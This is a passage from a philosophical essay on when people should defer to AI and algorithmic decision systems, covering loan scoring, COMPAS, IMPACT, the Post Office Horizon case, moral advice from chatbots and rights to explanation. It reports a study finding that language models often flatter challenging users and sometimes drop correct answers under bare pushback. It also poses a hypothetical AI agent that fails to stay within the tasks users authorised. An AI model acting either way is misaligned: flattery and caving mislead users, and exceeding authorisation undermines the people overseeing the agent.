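Disagreeing with the model is not enough reason to overrule it. If the officer who is right 75 percent of the time overrules the model on all 130 applications where they disagree, *q* is only 45/130, or about 0.35. His final accuracy falls to 75 percent, the same as without the model.

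A warning sign justifies overruling the model, which is wrong 15 percent of the time, only if the verdicts it marks are more likely to be wrong than right. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the sign must be more than 85/15, or about 5.7, times as common among the model's mistakes as among its correct verdicts. If the model were right 95 percent of the time, the sign would need to be more than 19 times as common. As systems improve, fewer of the facts people notice will justify overruling them.

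The threshold of one half assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Let *L* be the harm of leaving a wrong verdict in place and *W* the harm of reversing a right one. If correct decisions do no harm, overruling is worthwhile when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, that is, when *q* is greater than *W*/(*L* + *W*).

Suppose a doctor thinks missing a cancer is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. If the system reports that a scan is clear, she should order the test anyway when the chance that the report is wrong exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the system flags a possible cancer, she should dismiss the flag only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent.

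Under these thresholds, she can have to follow verdicts that are probably wrong. If only 19 percent of the patients the system flags at a screening clinic are sick, she would be right about 81 percent of them if she dismissed every flag. That is still below the 91 percent threshold, so she should order the test unless she knows something more about the patient.

### Does the view collapse into preemption?

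Under Lange's rule, people should defer most of the time, and defenders of preemption also allow exceptions. According to Jäger, Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, lets laypeople reject an authority's claim if other authorities disagree, if the authority has made a logical mistake, or if the claim implies something false in another field. Preemptionists also limit authority to a domain, and evidence that a source is unreliable counts against treating it as an authority. They can therefore easily accept three of Lange's four conditions.

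They have more trouble accounting for evidence that the system lacked. Grundmann and Jan Constantin imagine an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. Grundmann and Constantin agree that she may use what she saw, but argue that the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain, because her way of checking is at least as good as his. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose his authority on the question if she did see the comet, which would be odd because she would have confirmed his prediction.

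Jäger's objection is a good one, but the two views would rarely lead to different decisions. Some critics of preemption accept it when the user knows nothing about the question and the authority is highly reliable. The main practical difference is what the officer has to do before he defers. If the verdict replaces his reasons, he can stop reading the file once he has the score. Under Lange's rule, he has to keep reading to find out whether it contains a broken leg. A lender has to pay for that time on every application, including the great majority where the officer finds nothing.

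### Recognising an exception

An officer needs more than a score to apply the conditions. The lender has to tell him which applicants it tested the model on, what errors it has found and which inputs the model uses. Lange therefore wants systems to come with ongoing reliability checks and a way for users to detect exceptions.

The loan officer can learn from only some of his exceptions, since he never finds out whether the people he refuses would have repaid. He could turn away good borrowers for years because of a bad hunch. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions.

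Lange suggests giving the system the new evidence and asking for an updated assessment. A credit model can use the evidence only if the model has an input for it. A chatbot can take any evidence as input, but its response may be hard to interpret. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested each of 14 language models on 2,310 scripted scenarios. A simulated user challenged the model's answer with remarks such as "That's completely false." Another language model classified the replies, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

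The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of replies, softened it in 18 percent and abandoned it in 15 percent. Abandonment rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-5.2 to 40 percent for a small DeepSeek model. Models also apologised to the user, praised them or expressed agreement in 85 percent of replies, so a friendly tone was a poor guide to whether the answer had changed. The users' challenges asserted a mistake without offering new facts, so the results don't show how well models use real evidence. They do show that a changed answer doesn't prove the user had any evidence.

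### Whether an AI system can be an expert

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that high accuracy alone does not make an AI system an expert whose predictions people are obliged to rely on. They argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which AI systems lack. They say a person who successfully makes a system part of their own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. In the hospital, the doctor working with the diagnostic system might qualify, but the system alone would not. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, the paper allows AI systems only "weak authority" in certain contexts.

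*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes an argument that language models cannot be authorities because an authority must know or understand much more than a novice does, knowing requires beliefs, and language models have none. One could accept this conclusion, or claim that the models do have beliefs. The philosopher Rico Hauswald responds instead by redefining authority in functional terms. On his account, deferring to a system means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to settle what to believe, and the outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth.

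Mizrahi objects that language models are "bullshit machines" whose outputs don't deserve this kind of respect, and that the models can't take responsibility for mistakes. Hauswald answered in *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* (2026). The question is fair, since people are right to believe thermometers, which have no concern for the truth either. Responsibility matters a great deal to a refused loan applicant who wants someone to answer for the decision, but a model's inability to take it doesn't affect how likely she is to repay.

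Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think much of this dispute rests on a misunderstanding. They say people who compare AI to experts are trying to prove only that it can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* objects to redefining terms to suit AI, and recommends reasoning about a system as if it were a human witness while remembering that the comparison is only a model.

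For the officer's decision, Hauswald's definition seems enough, because a reliable score is evidence about repayment whether or not anything understands it. Understanding matters in unusual cases. A human underwriter who knows why missed payments predict default can recognise that an applicant's payments stopped because her bank's computers failed, while a simple scoring model would score her like anyone else. This lack of understanding is a reason for someone to look out for such cases, but not to ignore the score in ordinary ones.

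### Able and prepared to help

By Jäger's definition, an authority must be in a substantially better position to know than the person relying on them, so someone who is right 80 percent of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. The authority must also be "able, and prepared, to help" that person reach their own goals in seeking knowledge. A specialist who can't or won't explain anything to laypeople is an expert but not an authority for them.

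Competence without willingness can take more harmful forms. *False Authorities* (Jäger 2024) distinguishes quacks, who wrongly believe that they are competent, from charlatans, who believe or know that they are not. What Lackey calls predatory experts fit neither category, because they are competent but use their status as a cover for exploiting people. They would pass a test of knowledge that would expose quacks and charlatans.

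A credit model has no intentions, so for AI this condition has to be about what the system's developers built it to do and how it behaves in use. A model that accurately predicted which borrowers will pay the most in late fees would help a lender seeking profit, but it would badly mislead an adviser who relied on its recommendations to find affordable loans for clients. Lange points out that AI systems don't face the social and economic pressures that human experts do. But the companies that build and sell them do face those pressures.

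Lange adopts Jäger's definition, but none of his four conditions specifically concerns whether a system is prepared to help. Evidence of bias would cover some cases, if someone has found it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) addresses this separately, requiring a trustworthy AI agent to show competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous behavior".

Suppose a developer tests a highly capable AI agent and finds that it does not reliably stay within the tasks its users have authorised. This wouldn't show that the agent's advice was bad, because the finding is about its actions, not the truth of its answers. But even with good evidence of what the agent can do, the developer would lack grounds for relying on it to do only what people ask.

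## The case for keeping some judgements human, however accurate the system

Some writers think people should keep certain decisions even when they have no specific reason, such as a broken leg or an applicant from an untested group, to doubt the system's verdict. In their view, accuracy is not the only thing that matters to the people a decision affects. Their arguments concern who answers for the decision, who makes the moral choices built into a model, how a system treats the people it judges, and whether anyone should take a moral judgement on trust. Each argument has to be weighed against the harm a less accurate judge does.

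### Someone has to answer for the decision

A refused applicant can ask the officer why he turned her down. He should be able to give a reason, listen to her reply, and admit it if he was wrong. An officer who only passes on a score can tell her the score but can't defend it.

In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a similar case in housing. In July 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother, Carmen, wanted him to move into her apartment, so the manager of her complex had to screen him. The manager used CrimSAFE, a product that searches criminal records and reports only whether it has found something disqualifying. CrimSAFE reported a disqualifying record, and the manager turned Mikhail away. He had no convictions. The report didn't give the date, nature or outcome of any charge, so the manager could not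 have told Carmen what her son was supposed to have done.

People sometimes defer to avoid having to answer for a decision. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, imagines John, a laboratory worker who is so afraid of making mistakes that he lets his lab partner interpret all the data, then blames the partner when something goes wrong. An officer could use a model in the same way, but the model couldn't object to being blamed, as John's partner could.

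The best reply is that a person can be responsible for a decision without making the judgement behind it. A doctor who prescribes based on a blood test is responsible for ordering the right test from a competent laboratory and acting sensibly on the result, but she doesn't redo the chemistry. A lender could likewise name a senior manager who has to defend the model, correct its mistakes and compensate the people it wrongly refuses. That would do more for the applicant than a conversation with a junior officer who had no say in choosing the model.

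Putting a person between the system and the public can also make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the person closest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Accountability therefore requires someone with the authority to change a decision, which is also what legal rights to human review try to secure. That person doesn't have to judge every application afresh.

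### Choosing the target and the cut-off

Before anyone can measure a model's accuracy, somebody has to decide what it should predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed how much this choice matters in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. They studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that patients who needed more care would cost more.

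The system's cost predictions were about equally good for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

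Testing the program's cost predictions would not have revealed the problem, because it predicted costs well. Whether extra help should go to the most expensive patients or the sickest ones is a moral question, and predicting costs better wouldn't settle it.

Choosing a cut-off also involves a moral judgement. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose chance of default is above 10 percent. Of every ten applicants at that line, nine would repay and one would default. With this cut-off, the lender treats one default as being as bad as turning away nine people who would have repaid, and those nine might weigh the two harms differently.

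Even measuring fairness requires a choice. *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) discusses COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants in the same risk category reoffended at the same rate whatever their race.

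Both claims can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60 percent of those a program labels high-risk, and 20 percent of those it labels low-risk, are later rearrested.

| | Labelled high-risk | Rearrested | High-risk label among those not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 50 | 40 | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| **Group B** | 25 | 30 | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The high-risk label is equally informative in both groups, but people in group A who stay out of trouble are more than twice as likely to get it. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

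Defenders of deference can reply that human judges make the same choices without writing them down. A bail judge has some idea of how much risk is too much, and the judge in the next courtroom may have a different one. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the health program, and help repair it, because its target was explicit. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, their measure of bias fell by 84 percent.

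I think the reply largely succeeds against keeping humans in charge of each case.

 

People should still choose the target and cut-off, ideally people who have to defend the choice in public. Once they have chosen, an officer has no reason to choose again for each applicant.

### Systems people could not reasonably endorse

Public schools in Washington, DC used a scoring system called IMPACT to find and remove ineffective teachers. The district fired teachers with scores in about the bottom 2 percent in 2010 and the bottom 5 percent in 2011. A large part of the score could come from a "value-added" model, which uses pupils' annual test results to estimate how much a teacher contributed to their progress.

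Rubel and colleagues argue that the district wronged the teachers it fired. Losing a job is a harm, but firing someone can be justified, so the harm alone doesn't show that the teachers were wronged. They propose that it is permissible to subject people to a system only if it fits principles that each of them could reasonably endorse. The idea comes from Kant and later philosophers who hold that people should be able to justify their conduct to those it affects. A reasonable person accepts fair burdens, so a teacher can't reject a system merely because she might score badly.

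IMPACT fails the test, in their view, on four grounds:

- **Reliability.** The American Statistical Association warns that teachers account for only about 1 to 14 percent of the variability in test scores, and that value-added rankings are unstable.
- **Responsibility.** A teacher may score badly because she set unsuitable work or because her classroom has no air conditioning, and only the first is her fault. In the city's poorest ward, 88 percent of pupils came from low-income families.
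- **Stakes.** Teachers might accept the same score as private feedback, but the district used it to end careers.
- **Relative burden.** Minority teachers tended to work in the poorest wards, where scores were lower.

Alyson Perschke, a fourth-grade teacher, did so well in classroom observations that her evaluators asked to film her as an example to others. Her value-added score still pulled her overall rating down to average. In Tennessee, a similar system rated two teachers partly on school-wide results in subjects they didn't teach. One lost a bonus, and the other lost her chance to be considered for tenure.

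Better predictions would answer the objection that a system is unreliable, but not necessarily the objection that it penalises people for things they aren't responsible for. The COMPAS questionnaire includes questions about how old a defendant was when his parents separated and whether a parent was ever jailed. Even if the answers predict reoffending well, he can still object if his parents' separation adds to his sentence. He would have less reason to object if the state used the same answers to decide who gets drug treatment or help with housing, which is closer to what COMPAS was designed for.

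Pupils and their parents also have a stake in IMPACT. Dee and Wyckoff (2015), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, compared teachers just above and just below its cut-offs. The threat of dismissal made low-scoring teachers over 50 percent more likely to leave voluntarily, and those who stayed raised their IMPACT scores. Anyone who distrusts the scores will discount that improvement. But Adnot, Dee and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS*, found that pupils' test results also improved when low-scoring teachers left. A parent could reasonably ask why her child should have a weaker teacher to make the evaluation fairer to staff.

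Judgement by head teachers, the alternative to IMPACT, has to meet the same criteria. Head teachers have favourites, and Rubel and colleagues accept that reducing favouritism was a plausible reason for using IMPACT. Their criteria rule out some ways of judging people, whether a person or a model does the judging, but don't show that a person should always do it.

### Taking moral judgement on trust

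If a friend who knows about animals says that fish feel pain, it seems fine to believe her. It seems odder to believe that eating fish is wrong just because she says so. Philosophers call the second kind of statement moral testimony. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls it "pure" when it comes without supporting reasons.

The oddity of moral deference is a puzzle for moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of what people think. Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) argues that if some moral facts are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than deferring to a geographer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that deferring on moral questions is suspicious for the same reason as deferring to an equal on any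 other subject. This explanation would allow deferring to a person or system that was clearly better at moral judgement, if anyone could establish that it was.

Hills thinks testimony fails to provide moral understanding. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of why and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons for a given conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. These abilities take practice, so a person can't acquire them by being told the answer.

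Suppose a chatbot tells a loan officer that it would be wrong to refuse a widow who missed two payments after her husband's funeral. If he accepts this without understanding why, he won't know whether to refuse the next applicant, who missed two payments during a divorce.

Hills also thinks an action deserves moral credit only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because honesty is good for business. Hills adds one who does so only because somebody told him it was right. This second shopkeeper means well, but he isn't responding to what makes giving correct change right. Hills accepts that some people should nevertheless trust others' moral judgement. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, and who should probably believe the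 women who point it out.

Sliwa argues that there is no special problem with moral testimony. People rely on it whenever they ask for moral advice, and often have good reason to. In one of her examples, a couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. They ask a friend because they would benefit from a yes and don't trust themselves to be impartial. Other people ask because a friend has had more practice at noticing unfairness, just as an experienced doctor has at reading X-rays.

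Hills distinguishes taking advice from pure testimony because people who take advice think it through for themselves. Sliwa replies that a biased person may do better not to think further, since he might then talk himself out of good advice.

She gives other explanations for why some cases of deference seem odd. Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his new suit. His ignorance is appalling, but since he doesn't know, he is right to ask. Eleanor gives up meat because a reliable friend says that eating it is wrong. Her mistake is to rely on one person about a question that divides thoughtful people, since another reliable friend might have told her the opposite. Trusting one art expert about a disputed Monet would be the same mistake.

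*Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that even if understanding is better than mere knowledge, ignoring reliable testimony doesn't produce understanding. This seems right, and it matters more when the decision is about someone else. Hills's argument about moral credit concerns the decision-maker's character. A wrongly jailed defendant gains nothing from the judge having worked out the answer himself. Defendants do benefit, though, from a judge who understands the reasons well enough to apply them to an unusual case.

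### AI systems as moral advisers

Sliwa's point about controversy counts against deferring to AI on many moral questions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program for advising doctors. A medical ethicist trains it on cases, rating how far each possible response respects four duties, such as doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The ethicist also says which response is right. The program needs one definite answer per case, so it can't learn from two trainers who disagree. A doctor who defers to it is in effect deferring to the ethicist who trained it, and another, equally qualified ethicist might have trained it to give different advice.

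A language model's moral advice can depend on which version someone uses, even though the models learn from text by many people. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the total good and less to individual rights.

The track-record argument is also hard to apply to moral questions. A lender can count how many borrowers repaid, but nobody can say a model is right about 340 of 400 moral questions without first answering them. Researchers can test whether a model gives the same answer when they reword a question and whether it gets the relevant facts right, but a model could pass both tests and still give bad moral advice.

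Chatbots do give reasons, however, so their advice need not be pure testimony. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential. A user who questions a chatbot's reasons and tests them on other cases might gain some of the abilities Hills describes. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2020) propose systems that question users' reasoning and leave the conclusion to them. Whether chatbots help in practice depends on whether people examine the reasons or just adopt the answer.

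### How people rate and follow AI moral advice

People often rate AI moral advice highly. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. On average, they rated GPT-4's evaluations above the human ones. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* replies that the human evaluations came from undergraduates and attributes the preference to the model's style.

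Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, made a more demanding comparison, between GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

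In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) note that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of those columns. They used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release and gave the model a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. In a pilot study, people who compared the two pieces of advice without knowing their sources chose the AI's 57 percent of the time. A small panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5 percent of the time, too close to an even split to show a preference.

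The main experiment randomly assigned 642 people to three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and preferred to ask an AI in 27.4 percent of cases. The second saw both pieces of advice with their sources and chose the AI's in 46.8 percent. The third saw the advice without the sources and chose the AI's in 53.7 percent. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful, so the different questions may explain some of the jump from 27.4 percent. The last two groups answered the same question, and naming the source lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points.

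These studies all measure how good the advice seems, so none can show that it is right. Other experiments have tested whether people follow it. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. They then showed each participant one of six answers before asking about a runaway trolley that would kill five people. Some participants had to decide whether to divert it onto a track where it would kill one person, and others whether to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it.

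The advice influenced judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. Eighty percent said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the judgements they thought they would have made also tended to match it. The researchers recruited 1,851 people and, as planned, analysed only the 767 who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. The effect might be weaker among people who paid less attention.

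Knowing an adviser longer doesn't seem to make people much harder to sway. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with an adviser for three months, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then chose among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 cadets changed their answers. The share who changed was almost the same for robot and human advisers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again. Sixteen ended up with their original answer. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

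Many of these people moved in whichever direction the advice pointed, unlike Sliwa's engaged couple, who chose a friend they had reason to trust. That is a good reason for decision-makers not to defer to chatbots on contested moral questions, but it doesn't extend to every output of a credit model. An officer can defer to the model's prediction that an applicant has a 12 percent chance of default without also deferring to a recommendation to refuse, which adds a judgement about how much risk justifies turning someone away.

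### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

The most notorious British case of deference to a computer involved Horizon, accounting software with no machine learning, which the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster liable for the difference. It also prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters itself for theft, fraud or false accounting, so it both claimed the missing money and decided whom to charge.

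The law made Horizon's figures difficult to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission considered this rule impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held much of that evidence in their records.

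In 2010 the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault and asked for more data, but the trial went ahead and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. Days before the trial, Post Office lawyers had received a note about a bug that affected branch accounts, but they didn't disclose it to the defence. The jury convicted Misra, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

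In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a case brought by 555 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. The court found that the Post Office had effectively reversed the burden of proof by treating Horizon's shortfalls as real losses and leaving defendants to prove otherwise. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more convictions.

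The Post Office deferred to its Horizon accounting system and gave subpostmasters no means of challenging it, which kept the Post Office from learning that it was wrong. Subpostmasters' complaints were evidence about Horizon, but the Post Office often treated them as excuses and told some callers that nobody else was having problems. Some defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, and their convictions then made Horizon look more reliable.

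The Post Office's mistake was to presume that Horizon was reliable and then obstruct the people who could have tested it. It had not established how often the shortfalls Horizon reported matched real losses, so the case doesn't show that people should refuse to defer to accurate systems.

People would need a way to challenge even a very accurate accounting system. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 accounts. That produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If subpostmasters steal from another 14 branches each year, half of the people the software implicates are innocent. An innocent subpostmaster needs the transaction records and error logs for her branch to show that she did not steal.

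## The case that affected people are owed an explanation

Unlike a subpostmaster charged with theft, the refused loan applicant faces no accusation, and the lender may have assessed her correctly, so it is less obvious that the lender owes her anything beyond the decision. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that it owes her an explanation. Other philosophers agree that institutions have a duty to explain but disagree about where the duty comes from, and therefore about what the lender should write and who should get to read it.

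### Vredenburgh's argument

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and burden nobody so heavily that they could reasonably reject it.

She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. It includes having a say in what the rules are, planning one's behaviour to meet them, and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected. Planning is close to recourse, and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected is close to contestation. Having a say goes further than either, because the applicant may want the lender to change a rule for everyone.

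Vredenburgh uses Kafka's novel *The Trial* to explain why this interest matters. The police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and a year later he is executed. He could not have obeyed rules he didn't know, or answered a charge nobody stated. People in real institutions are in a milder version of his position when a few make the rules and everyone else has little choice but to live under them. Punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to stay within the law, and a competition for jobs is unfair if only some candidates know what employers want. People who can easily leave an institution need less protection from it, but few can do without a job or credit.

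Opacity threatens this interest. Bureaucracies were hard to understand long before they used computers, and complex or secret algorithms add to the problem. Sarah Bax taught maths in Washington, DC, where some of her colleagues lost their jobs because of their IMPACT scores. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the scores, and Bax asked how the district could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

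An explanation protects the interest by giving people what they need to advocate for themselves. To comment on a rule or dispute how someone applied it, a person needs what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. In 2017 the US communications regulator invited the public to comment on repealing net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all data equally. If it had asked only whether providers should treat data equally, most people would have had nothing useful to say.

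Vredenburgh argues that to plan, a person needs to know the rule and some facts about cause and effect in the world, not in the model. "With $5,000 more income, you would have got the loan" describes how the model's score responds to an input. Vredenburgh would have the lender say what tends to make people able to repay. Applicants who acted on that would become more likely to repay, not just look more likely to, which should reassure lenders who worry about applicants gaming the score.

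But many lenders do not know enough to meet this demand, because a model can predict repayment without identifying its causes. Vredenburgh accepts that finding those causes requires social science.

### Kyle Behm

One objection is that affected people need only evidence that something has gone wrong, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh tests this with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer rejected him. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed Behm with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier, but he had received no complaints about his behaviour in the jobs he had held since. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that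 the companies were using the tests to discriminate.

Behm never got an explanation, and the word "red" was enough for his father to act on. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer was using the score to judge her trustworthiness, or that credit scores are a doubtful guide to trustworthiness. Without the employer's reasons, she can't tell what to object to.

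This is a good reply, but the case supports free legal advice at least as strongly as it supports explanations. Behm's father needed very little information because he knew the law, and a longer letter might not have helped someone who didn't. Vredenburgh also says in a note that the case doesn't show that employers must explain most of their hiring decisions, because discrimination may be a special kind of wrong.

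### Whether the cost is tolerable

The last step of Vredenburgh's argument faces a dilemma. An explanation simple enough for anyone to follow may be too crude to use, but writing a detailed one for each person would cost institutions too much. She proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts who can help them apply those rules.

Knowing a system's general rules can help people challenge its decisions. Australia's "Robodebt" system spread people's yearly income evenly over the year to find those who had received too much in benefits. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of seasonal work, then claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. The system would assume she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight and send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show their notices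 were wrong without knowing anything else about how the system had handled their cases.

Experts can help when a notice doesn't explain enough by itself. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns, such as one personality test that repeatedly screens out job applicants with the same diagnosis.

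Some models are too complex for anyone to state even their general rules accurately. Vredenburgh argues that whether an institution may use such a model depends on what is at stake. An institution that hands out punishments or entitlements may not use a procedure so opaque that people can't learn how to comply with it. Rougher explanations are acceptable for competitive benefits such as jobs, provided that they leave all the competitors equally well informed.

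Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement, so a lender might have to give up its most accurate model. Using a simpler model, the lender would then refuse some applicants it would otherwise have approved. Vredenburgh acknowledges that complex models can help distribute benefits fairly, and critics who think proof of reliability matters more than explanation can use this against her.

### Consent and trust

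Companies usually need people's permission to use their personal data, and that permission means little unless people know roughly what they are agreeing to. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue that companies using machine learning often can't tell people this in advance, because they can't predict what their models will infer from the data or what else they will want to use it for. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Kim and Routledge conclude that a company asking for consent is also asking for trust, so it has to give people some reason to trust it, such as a commitment to explain itself afterwards.

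People the company has harmed or wronged can then demand to know what happened and why. Kim and Routledge give the example of Jamie Hansson and her husband, who both applied for an Apple Card in 2019. His credit limit was 20 times higher than hers, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Without a better explanation, she couldn't tell who was responsible or what they needed to put right. Kim and Routledge add that a genuine apology includes an explanation.

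They also think that people who have suffered no harm can ask how a company has used their data. A patient who lets a surgeon remove some tissue has not agreed to every later use of it in research, and should be able to refuse. To find out whether the company has wronged them, people also need updates on how it has used their data.

Kim and Routledge want explanations to cover both the model in general and the particular decision. They show the difference with a simple model that multiplies each input *x* by a weight *β* and adds up the results:

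score = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₖ*x*ₖ

A general explanation lists the inputs with the largest weights, while a specific one lists those for which weight times value is largest for this person. The lender might measure each input by how many standard deviations (a measure of spread) the applicant is from the average.

| Input | Weight | Applicant's value | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
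| **Repayment history** | 30 | −0.2 | −6 |
| **Income** | 20 | −0.5 | −10 |
| **Age of oldest account** | 10 | −2.2 | −22 |

Repayment history has the largest weight in the model, but it accounts for only 6 of the 38 points she lost. The age of her oldest account has the smallest weight but lowered her score the most, because her account is unusually new. Many models don't simply add up their inputs, and Kim and Routledge accept that these are much harder to explain.

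Kim and Routledge say that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis when an institution doesn't need consent. This leaves a large gap in the argument from consent, since a court, for example, doesn't ask defendants for permission to assess them for bail. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest in such cases, because a defendant can't avoid the court.

### Public power

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that institutions owe explanations mainly to the public. He thinks power over other people always needs justifying, even when it is used well, because it threatens freedom, equality and a community's control over its own affairs. On his account, people who govern must follow proper procedures and have the community's authorisation, and citizens must be able to check that they meet both conditions. Lazar calls this need for checking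 the publicity requirement.

Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret lottery to appoint 100 litter constables and keeps no record of the result. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. The lottery did choose him, but he cannot show it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give him authority and failed.

An official might also make the right decision without having the authority to make it. Lazar says the person affected may then have no valid complaint, but everyone else does. Similarly, he cares less about the errors in individual Robodebt notices than about the discovery that the government was applying a rule it had no right to use.

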